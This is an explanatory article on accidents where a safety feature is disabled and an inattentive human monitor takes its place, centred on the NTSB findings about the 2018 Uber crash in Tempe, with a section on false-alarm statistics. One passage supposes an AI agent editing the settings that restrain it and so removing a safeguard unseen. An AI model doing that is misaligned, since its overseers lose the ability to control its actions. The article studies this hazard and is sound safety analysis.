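# Disabled safety features and inattentive human monitors in automated system failures

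## The pattern and the terms needed to describe it

Some accidents with automated systems follow the same pattern. The people who build or run a machine disable or weaken one of its safety features and rely on a person to watch for the danger instead. Nothing goes wrong at first, often for a long time, and when the danger does come, the person is not paying attention. This has happened in factories, aviation, medicine and self-driving cars, and now in software, where AI programs act on a computer by themselves and a person approves what they do.

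Set out in order, the pattern has six steps:

1. A safeguard interrupts normal work, often when nothing is wrong.
2. Someone removes the safeguard or weakens it.
3. A human monitor becomes the replacement, at least on paper.
4. The system works well for a long time.
5. The monitor's attention drifts.
6. A rare hazard arrives and meets neither defence.

Much of the harm in this sequence comes from the good stretch in step 4. If the hazard turns up about once a year, many clean months are to be expected whether or not the monitor is watching, but a manager can easily take them as proof that removing the safeguard was safe. The best documented example of the sequence is the crash of March 18, 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation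 Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber had deactivated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it, and that a phone had distracted the person behind the wheel.

### Safeguards and how they fail

A safeguard is any feature meant to prevent or limit harm, such as an automatic brake, an alarm, or a step that requires someone's approval. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* uses a slightly wider definition, which includes "any device, system, or action" that interrupts the chain of events after something has started to go wrong, or that reduces the consequences. By that definition, a person with a hand near the stop button is also a safeguard, so step 3 of the pattern replaces one safeguard with another, though the two may not be equally effective.

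An interlock is a safeguard that physically or logically prevents a machine from running in a dangerous state. One example is the switch that stops a microwave oven when its door opens. On factory machines, the interlock is usually on a guard. BSI's *Safety of machinery. Interlocking devices associated with guards* (2025), the British edition of the international standard, covers devices that stop the hazardous parts from working, typically while the guard is open.

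Bypassing a safeguard means switching it off, overriding it or working around it while the system keeps running. A mechanic who disconnects the brakes of a car on a lift has not bypassed a safeguard, because nobody is relying on the brakes.

A safeguard that detects danger can err in two ways. A false alarm is a warning or protective action when there is no real danger. A miss is a real danger that a device or person fails to detect or act on. Making a device more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, and designers of safety systems usually accept that tradeoff. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a common "fail-safe approach" in which engineers set the alarm threshold very low to miss as little as possible, most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators who have experienced enough of them respond more slowly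 or less often. A false alarm from a device that only beeps is a brief distraction, but one from automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car by itself when it detects an imminent collision, can cause a hard stop on an open road.

### Layers of protection

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) described high-technology systems as having many defensive layers. Some are engineered (alarms, physical barriers, automatic shutdowns), some rely on people such as pilots and control room operators, and some are procedures. Reason compared the layers to a stack of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

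Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and can lie dormant for years. Reason lists untrustworthy alarms among the latent conditions, so the pattern begins with these decisions, before anyone ignores or silences an alarm.

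Engineers can put numbers on the layers. In layer of protection analysis, as the glossary of P2SAC, a process-safety centre at Purdue University, defines it, the analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and combines how often the triggering event occurs with the probability that each independent layer fails. For a machine with one automatic safeguard and one human monitor, the sum is

accidents per year = *f* × *p*(safeguard fails) × *p*(monitor fails)

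where *f* is the number of dangerous situations per year. Take some invented figures. There are 10 such situations a year, the safeguard fails in 1 of 20, and an alert monitor also fails in 1 of 20. That gives 0.025 accidents a year, or one every forty years. Remove the safeguard and the figure is 0.5, one every two years. Now let the monitor's attention slip, so that the person misses half of the dangers instead of one in twenty, and there are five accidents a year. The removal multiplied the risk by 20 and the inattention multiplied it by another 10. A manager who allowed for the first factor and forgot the second would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

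The multiplication only works if the layers are independent. Under P2SAC's definition, an independent protection layer must do its job without the triggering event or any other layer's action impairing it. AIChE likewise requires that the failure of one safety layer cannot compromise another. A person can count as a protection layer under P2SAC's terms, but someone watching a reliable machine has trouble meeting the independence requirement because how closely they watch depends on how well the machine has been running.

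The Swiss cheese metaphor fits this pattern least well in its emphasis on chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the metaphor draws attention to randomness in accidents "as opposed to deliberate action". Chance plays a smaller part here, because someone deliberately disables one safeguard and the uneventful months that follow make the remaining one, the human monitor, less attentive. Reason's theory can still account for this, since a management decision to run without a safeguard meets his definition of a latent condition. But drawing the safeguards as separate slices makes it easy to overlook how removing one can weaken another.

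### Who removes the safeguard, and why

Four parties can carry out step 2. The first is the developer, who ships or tests a product with a protective feature turned off. That decision applies to every unit, and the people exposed to the result had no part in it. The second is the operator, who runs a machine day to day. Examples are a machinist who defeats the switch on a guard and the control room staff at Chernobyl, who, as Reason recounts, switched off successive safety systems before the explosion. The third is the end user, a customer or employee who turns off a warning or tells software to stop asking for confirmation. The fourth is the automated system itself. A program that can run commands and edit files may also be able to edit the settings that restrain it. If it does so, nobody has chosen a replacement for the safeguard, and the human monitor may not know it is gone.

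People disable safety features for different reasons, including false alarms, speed, cost and technical conflicts. A technical conflict arises when two systems would both try to control the same brakes, or when a job cannot be done with the protection in place. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, reviewed research on factory machines and found all of these reasons, though perhaps not a plain wish to take risks. The most frequent reasons included repair and maintenance tasks that are impossible with the safeguard on, poor visibility of the work, unreliable protective devices, disturbance of production and weak commitment from management. Their earlier review listed 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards, grouped under ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguarding, behaviour, and corporate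 climate.

The reasons for disabling a safety feature should be kept separate because they call for different fixes. A better detector removes the incentive that false alarms create, but it doesn't help a worker whose guard blocks the view of the cutting tool or a company that is behind schedule.

### The person who takes over the watch

The replacement in step 3 has several names. In a test vehicle, it is the safety driver, who must watch the automated driving system and take over when it fails. The NTSB calls this person the "vehicle operator". The general term is "human in the loop", an arrangement in which a person must monitor, approve or be able to stop what an automated system does.

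That expression covers jobs that have little in common. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human has to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies feedback that engineers use to train the system further. A person who supervises an AI agent may now have to do all three jobs at once, on top of the task the agent was meant to help with.

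An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. An agent can delete a file directly, while a chatbot's bad advice has an effect only if the user follows it. Many agents therefore issue permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. Each prompt is a safeguard, and it interrupts normal work in the way step 1 describes. Mitchell and colleagues report that users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a decline known as approval fatigue.

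Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) identify in *The Oversight Fallacy* four things a person needs to monitor an automated system properly: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, enough visibility into its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time to matter. One laboratory is a narrow evidence base, but the list is useful in other settings. Putting someone in a seat or in front of an approve button does not by itself provide any of these.

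### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why human monitoring of automated systems is weak. The paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it mainly concerns chemical and power plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to automate the operator away, but can automate only the tasks that someone has worked out how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to how to support the person doing them.

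Human operators of an automatic system nearly always still have to watch it and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that taking over requires abilities that automation gradually weakens.

Operators who only monitor a process lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. Skills decay without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, because they build it up by controlling the plant and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

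Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Because a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, it also requires above-average skill, which the person taking over probably lacks.

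Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible". Later experiments give a more detailed picture, and "impossible" is a strong claim. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

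The company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so even a monitor who stays awake cannot check its decisions as they happen. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good automatic controller can even mask a developing fault by correcting for it until it is too large to correct.

Bainbridge still saw a role for people, depending on how much time a failure allows. If it leaves several minutes to respond, a person may be able to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge held that a reliable automatic response is necessary, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By that standard, replacing an automatic emergency brake with a human monitor is a mistake. The paper's final irony is that the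 most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's argument through case studies in three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It added a new irony from cloud computing, where cheap resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures to use them. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents with the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe the evidence for agents as still emerging, but the mechanism they propose is recognisably Bainbridge's.

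### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Bainbridge explains the failing monitor better than the missing safeguard. A vocabulary for both came fourteen years later, when Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, sorted people's dealings with automation into four kinds:

- **Use** is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its operators.
- **Misuse** is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions.
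- **Disuse** is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it.
- **Abuse** is the automation of functions by designers, and its introduction by managers, without due regard for what it does to human performance.

Misuse includes automation complacency, which is checking an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails, and automation bias, the tendency to accept the system's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. It does not mean sabotage or carelessness with the equipment, as the everyday word might suggest. Disuse is often a reasonable response to a bad alarm. Parasuraman and Riley put much of the blame on designers who choose the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the danger is. When the danger is rare enough, most of the alarms from even a good detector will be false.

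The drifting attention of step 5 is misuse. The removal in step 2 is disuse when the people who work with a device silence it or stop using it. The term fits less well when a developer removes the device, because the developer does not operate the machine. A developer who removes an automatic brake and tells a person to make up for its absence comes closer to abuse, which Parasuraman and Riley say tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation. Step 3 is a fair description of how that happens.

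They also argued that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so decisions made long before the accident can cause both halves of the pattern. The factors they list as affecting how well people monitor are workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it shows its state, almost none of which the monitor controls.

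## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. A driving system still in development, installed by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, was controlling the car, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in enough detail to estimate roughly how much each missing safeguard would have helped.

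### The last six seconds

Uber's system scanned the road with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (the positions already recorded for it) and a goal typical of its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The system gave objects classified as "other" no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

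The weak point was that the software discarded the tracking history whenever an object's class changed. This is a condensed version of the NTSB timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
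| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
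| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 m) away. At 44 mph, the car could have stopped in less than 30 m, even within Uber's own limit on braking. The software could detect sideways movement only by comparing an object's current and earlier positions. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no earlier positions to compare. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the Volvo's, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would.

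By 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane. The software classed her as an unknown, stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, but she was walking from left to right, into the planned route. Three tenths of a second later, the plan no longer worked and the software registered an emergency. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

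The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (2019) reported that it could not recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's analysis describes a narrower fault, in which the software could identify a pedestrian there but would not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed if their classification stayed the same, but Herzberg's kept changing.

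Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It trained safety drivers on a closed track with motorised dummies simulating jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The company had therefore prepared its human monitors for a hazard that its software could not anticipate. This is a defensible way to test an unfinished system if the monitors are watching.

### The one-second pause

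Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (jerk). When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression." The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and calculate another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over.

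The system alerted the driver only when the one-second pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. This timing comes from the NTSB final report and contradicts IEEE Spectrum, which reported that the alert sounded when the pause began. During the pause, the driver had to notice the danger without help, although the software had already detected it.

The system's behavior after the pause is harder to defend. If braking within the two limits could now prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits. If not, the system sounded an alert and started a gradual slowdown. It would not brake hard only to reduce the severity of an impact. But an emergency was defined as a situation in which braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, and after another second at 43 mph the car would be about 19 m closer. Unless the obstacle had moved or the detection had been wrong, the car was therefore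 very unlikely to brake hard in an emergency, although it could do so for less serious dangers.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber introduced action suppression because it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable because a needless hard stop can injure people in the car and in the one behind it. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms.

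The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a developmental system. It objected to combining the pause with the rule against braking to soften a crash, which left the safety driver as the main defence when the software could not avoid a collision.

### Why Volvo's brakes were off

Action suppression was a feature of Uber's own software. The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, called City Safety, which was off for a different reason. Press accounts often confused the two. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 made them easy to confuse because it described Volvo's safety functions as disabled under computer control, then gave Uber's statement that emergency braking manoeuvres were not enabled either, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Just Auto shortened this to say that Uber "had disabled emergency braking".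 A reader could easily conclude that Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking because it produced too many false alarms.

Volvo and Uber gave investigators two other reasons for disabling City Safety. Volvo's and Uber's radars operated on the same frequencies, so one system was highly likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to prioritize one command over the other if City Safety and Uber's software both tried to brake. Volvo therefore gave Uber the access it needed to make City Safety switch off automatically whenever Uber's system took control and come back on in manual driving. This did not violate any federal standard, because none required cars to have automatic emergency braking.

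A more accurate detector would not have resolved these technical conflicts, and changing the radar frequency would not have reduced false alarms in Uber's software. If Uber had solved either problem, the car might still have had one working emergency brake that night.

Uber's braking was also a poor substitute for Volvo's because it depended on the same software that had misclassified Herzberg. Volvo's City Safety system had its own radar and camera and would have judged the danger separately. This is close to the independence engineers expect of a protection layer, although both systems would still have used the same brakes. According to the preliminary report, a Volvo function for detecting driver alertness was also off under computer control.

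### What braking could have done

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what was still possible when the software registered the emergency. Between that moment and the impact the car travelled about 22 m, starting at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). Suppose that it had braked at once at Uber's limit of 7 m/s². The speed *v* at the point of impact follows from the standard formula, where *v*₀ is the starting speed, *a* the deceleration and *d* the distance:

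*v* = √(*v*₀² − 2*ad*) = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph

This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, which no real brakes do, and that Herzberg is still in the same place when the car arrives. At 17 mph instead of 39, the car would have had about a fifth of the kinetic energy. It would also have arrived nearly half a second later, by which time she might have taken another step out of its way.

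The same method gives an idea of how much each of Uber's limits mattered:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None beyond the planned slowing (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | stops less than 2 m short |

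The second row keeps both of Uber's limits and removes only the pause and the rule against braking to soften a crash. The improvement is about 4 mph. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is more time than the car had. By this estimate, the limit on how quickly the brakes could build up did more harm than action suppression, which got much of the attention after the crash.

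The last row uses the 0.92 g that Tempe police measured as the car's braking capacity on that stretch of road. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up the remaining margin, so it is not certain that the car could have stopped. Still, the hardware could brake considerably harder than the software allowed.

Volvo simulated in more detail what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulations, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Without any reaction from the driver, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to get past in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

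Volvo was assessing its own product, and the model assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The results are also a little hard to reconcile with the stated limits of City Safety. The system could prevent or lessen collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and slow the car by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling at slightly over 43 mph when the braking would have begun, and slowing it by 28 mph would have left it moving at about 15 mph.

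Outside evidence offers some support, however. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept The Self-Driving Uber Crash* called it "almost certain" that Volvo's system would have prevented or lessened the impact. The NTSB wrote more cautiously that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" it. The evidence for a much slower impact is strong, while the case for complete avoidance depends more on the model's assumptions.

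### The safety driver

Uber's procedures required the safety driver to keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal. An Uber spokeswoman said that using a phone while driving was a firing offence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

Records from the safety driver's phone streaming service show that a television programme was playing for the whole trip. A camera inside the car recorded where she was looking. During the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph covers more than 500 m. It came on the first lap of the route, on the same section of road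 where the crash later happened.

In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg. The operator looked up about one second before impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet recorded no interaction around that time.

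The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB, and had no disciplinary record. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* lists her total time in autonomous mode as 152 hours and notes that Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

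The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to avoid the crash. When the radar first detected her, the car was still leaving a bend, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet (74 m) away from her. A driver who began braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. Measured from the first radar detection, the driver would have had 3.5 seconds.

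The lower figure may even be an underestimate. It appears to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time to impact, but a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot than one travelling at constant speed. The car needed about 21 m to stop from 44 mph, so a calculation based on distance would leave the driver around 2.7 seconds to react.

It is more debatable how soon the driver could have seen the pedestrian. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer standing with a bicycle near the crash site, and the test driver could see her from 637 feet away. But the car was moving at 5 mph, and the test driver knew there was someone to look for. A human factors review by Visual Expert calls the police tests misguided and faults the police for ignoring documented evidence that people perform worse when they supervise self-driving vehicles.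 That criticism is also relevant to the NTSB's estimate, which describes how an attentive driver scans the road. Someone who has supervised a car for hours without touching the controls may respond more slowly, even while watching the road.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the driver took manual control three seconds later. This suggests that she responded to alerts and that a timely one might have helped on N. Mill Avenue, though one routine handover is weak evidence about emergencies. The alert there sounded only a fifth of a second before impact.

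### How Uber supervised its drivers

When this driver joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and recorded anything unusual. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It had installed a tablet that made recording events simpler, and it told the NTSB that using one person per car allowed it to run more cars.

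The tablet took over the second person's clerical work but left only one person to watch the road, and that driver now had to look away occasionally to use it. Uber also encouraged drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, but a driver alone in a car has no colleague there to report violations. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a concurring statement that Uber dropped the second person partly because testing was going so well. He called that automation complacency too, and on this view managers can stop checking a reliable system just as operators do.

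Because the driver was alone in the car, the inward-facing camera was the main way to check whether they were watching the road. Uber said that supervisors spot-checked the footage infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation, but it could not document how often. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings before the crash.

The results of Uber's checks should have prompted it to carry out more of them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy through these checks. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its disciplinary rules prescribed dismissal for using a phone at the wheel. The Tempe centre had posters banning phone use in the left seat. The company evidently knew about the problem and relied on a rule and the threat of punishment to control it, even though offenders were unlikely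 to be caught.

The NTSB operations report records that Uber's self-driving division had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations did the safety manager's work despite lacking experience in safety management. The division disabled Volvo's emergency braking because the radars interfered with each other, restricted hard braking because false alarms made it risky, and removed the second operator because the tablet made that person look unnecessary. Each decision made safety depend more on the same driver, but the company had nobody assigned to assess their combined effect and no process for doing so.

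The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Visual Expert finds the emphasis on the driver surprising because the NTSB wrote so much about people's inability to monitor automation.

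### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, after an internal audit and an external review. The internal audit recommended an independent system, like the one the car had when it left the factory, that would brake automatically when a common type of collision was imminent.

Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber stopped its own radars from interfering with Volvo's by moving them to a different frequency, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority when both tried to brake. The conflicts had been real, but the companies resolved them within nine months once they had a strong enough reason.

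Uber also changed its own software:

- It shortened the action suppression period in stages and then removed it.
- The car would now brake hard to soften a crash that it could not prevent.
- The limit on how quickly braking could build up rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Objects kept their tracking history when their class changed.
- The software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

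Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Braking that early would have prevented the crash. The test is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because engineers who know exactly how a system failed can usually fix that failure.

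Uber put two people back in each car, one of them responsible only for watching the road and taking over. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also set up a separate safety department and began work on a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four or five years. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, acknowledged the improvements in his US Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), but said the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers doing similar tests.

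Uber told investigators that removing action suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. However, the new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, whereas the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. The tests therefore could not show whether the software could have done without action suppression at the old speed. A slower car can wait longer before it has to brake, and has better sensor data by the time it does. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 m to stop from 25 mph and about 29 m from 45 mph.

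## How false alarms lead developers to switch protection off

Uber delayed its test car's emergency braking by one second because it worried about false alarms. The worry was reasonable, because when a danger is rare, most alarms from even a very good detector are false. But whether a developer should switch the detector off depends on how often the person left in charge would miss the danger, which is hard to know in advance and tends to change once the detector is off.

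### One threshold, two error rates

Signal detection theory is the standard account of how detectors make mistakes. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists then applied it to yes-or-no judgments. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In the example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so the tester has to choose a threshold for a positive result. With the threshold at 30, some healthy eyes test positive (false alarms) and some diseased eyes test negative (misses). Lowering it to 20 catches more of the disease but also produces more false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both errors.

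An automatic brake has the same problem. Its evidence is the sensor data as interpreted by its software, and its threshold is how strong that evidence must be before it brakes. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error because they make dangerous and harmless situations easier to tell apart. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is above 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they follow up everyone above 2%, they might find 95 of the cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of the healthy women.

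Which of those is better depends on how common the disease is and what each error costs. An appendix to the National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) sets out the rule. If *p* is the probability of danger in any one situation, the best threshold is

*L* = [(1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm] / [*p* × cost of a miss]

The detector should act when the evidence is at least *L* times as likely if the danger is present as if it is absent. In the National Academies' worked example, 10% of the people screened have a disease, a false alarm shortens a patient's life by 0.05 years and a miss shortens it by 0.5. That gives an *L* of 0.9, so doctors should act on roughly neutral evidence. If only 1% had the disease, *L* would be 9.9 and doctors should wait for evidence eleven times as strong.

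The threshold for acting on a possible danger should be strict when the danger is rare and lenient when missing it would cause serious harm. Both conditions apply to emergency braking, so two engineers who agree about the sensors can still disagree about when the car should brake.

According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms. Manufacturers accepted this, so pilots learned the false alarm rate in flight.

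### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

The share of alarms that are real, which researchers call the positive predictive value, is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms. With *h* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, it is

share of alarms that are real = *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose that 1 situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the detector catches 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations. Most people would call that an excellent detector. Over 10,000 situations it will almost certainly catch the one danger, but it will also go off in about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones:

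(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

About 1 alarm in 100 is real. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would barely change that share, because nearly all alarms come from harmless situations. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, before collision warnings were common. They wrote that sensitive systems with low false alarm rates already existed, but that only a small proportion of warnings would be about real collisions because collisions are so rare. Swets and colleagues report a more extreme case, a plastic explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered for luggage. It had a detection rate of 95%, a false alarm rate of 5%,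 and an estimated 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. By the formula above, that implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags.

In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used air traffic controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the US centres that handle aircraft en route. Conflict alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that a system for upper airspace in West Africa produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which expert reviewers judged 313 to be false.

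An alarm that is real only 1% of the time can still be very informative. In the example, the chance of danger is 1 in 10,000 before the detector reports anything, about 1 in 100 when the alarm sounds, and about 1 in a million when the detector stays silent. A hundredfold increase in risk is a good reason to look up, but it may not feel like one to a person who has heard sixty false alarms that week.

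### Crying wolf

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond to later ones slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering fewer alarms when fewer were real. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

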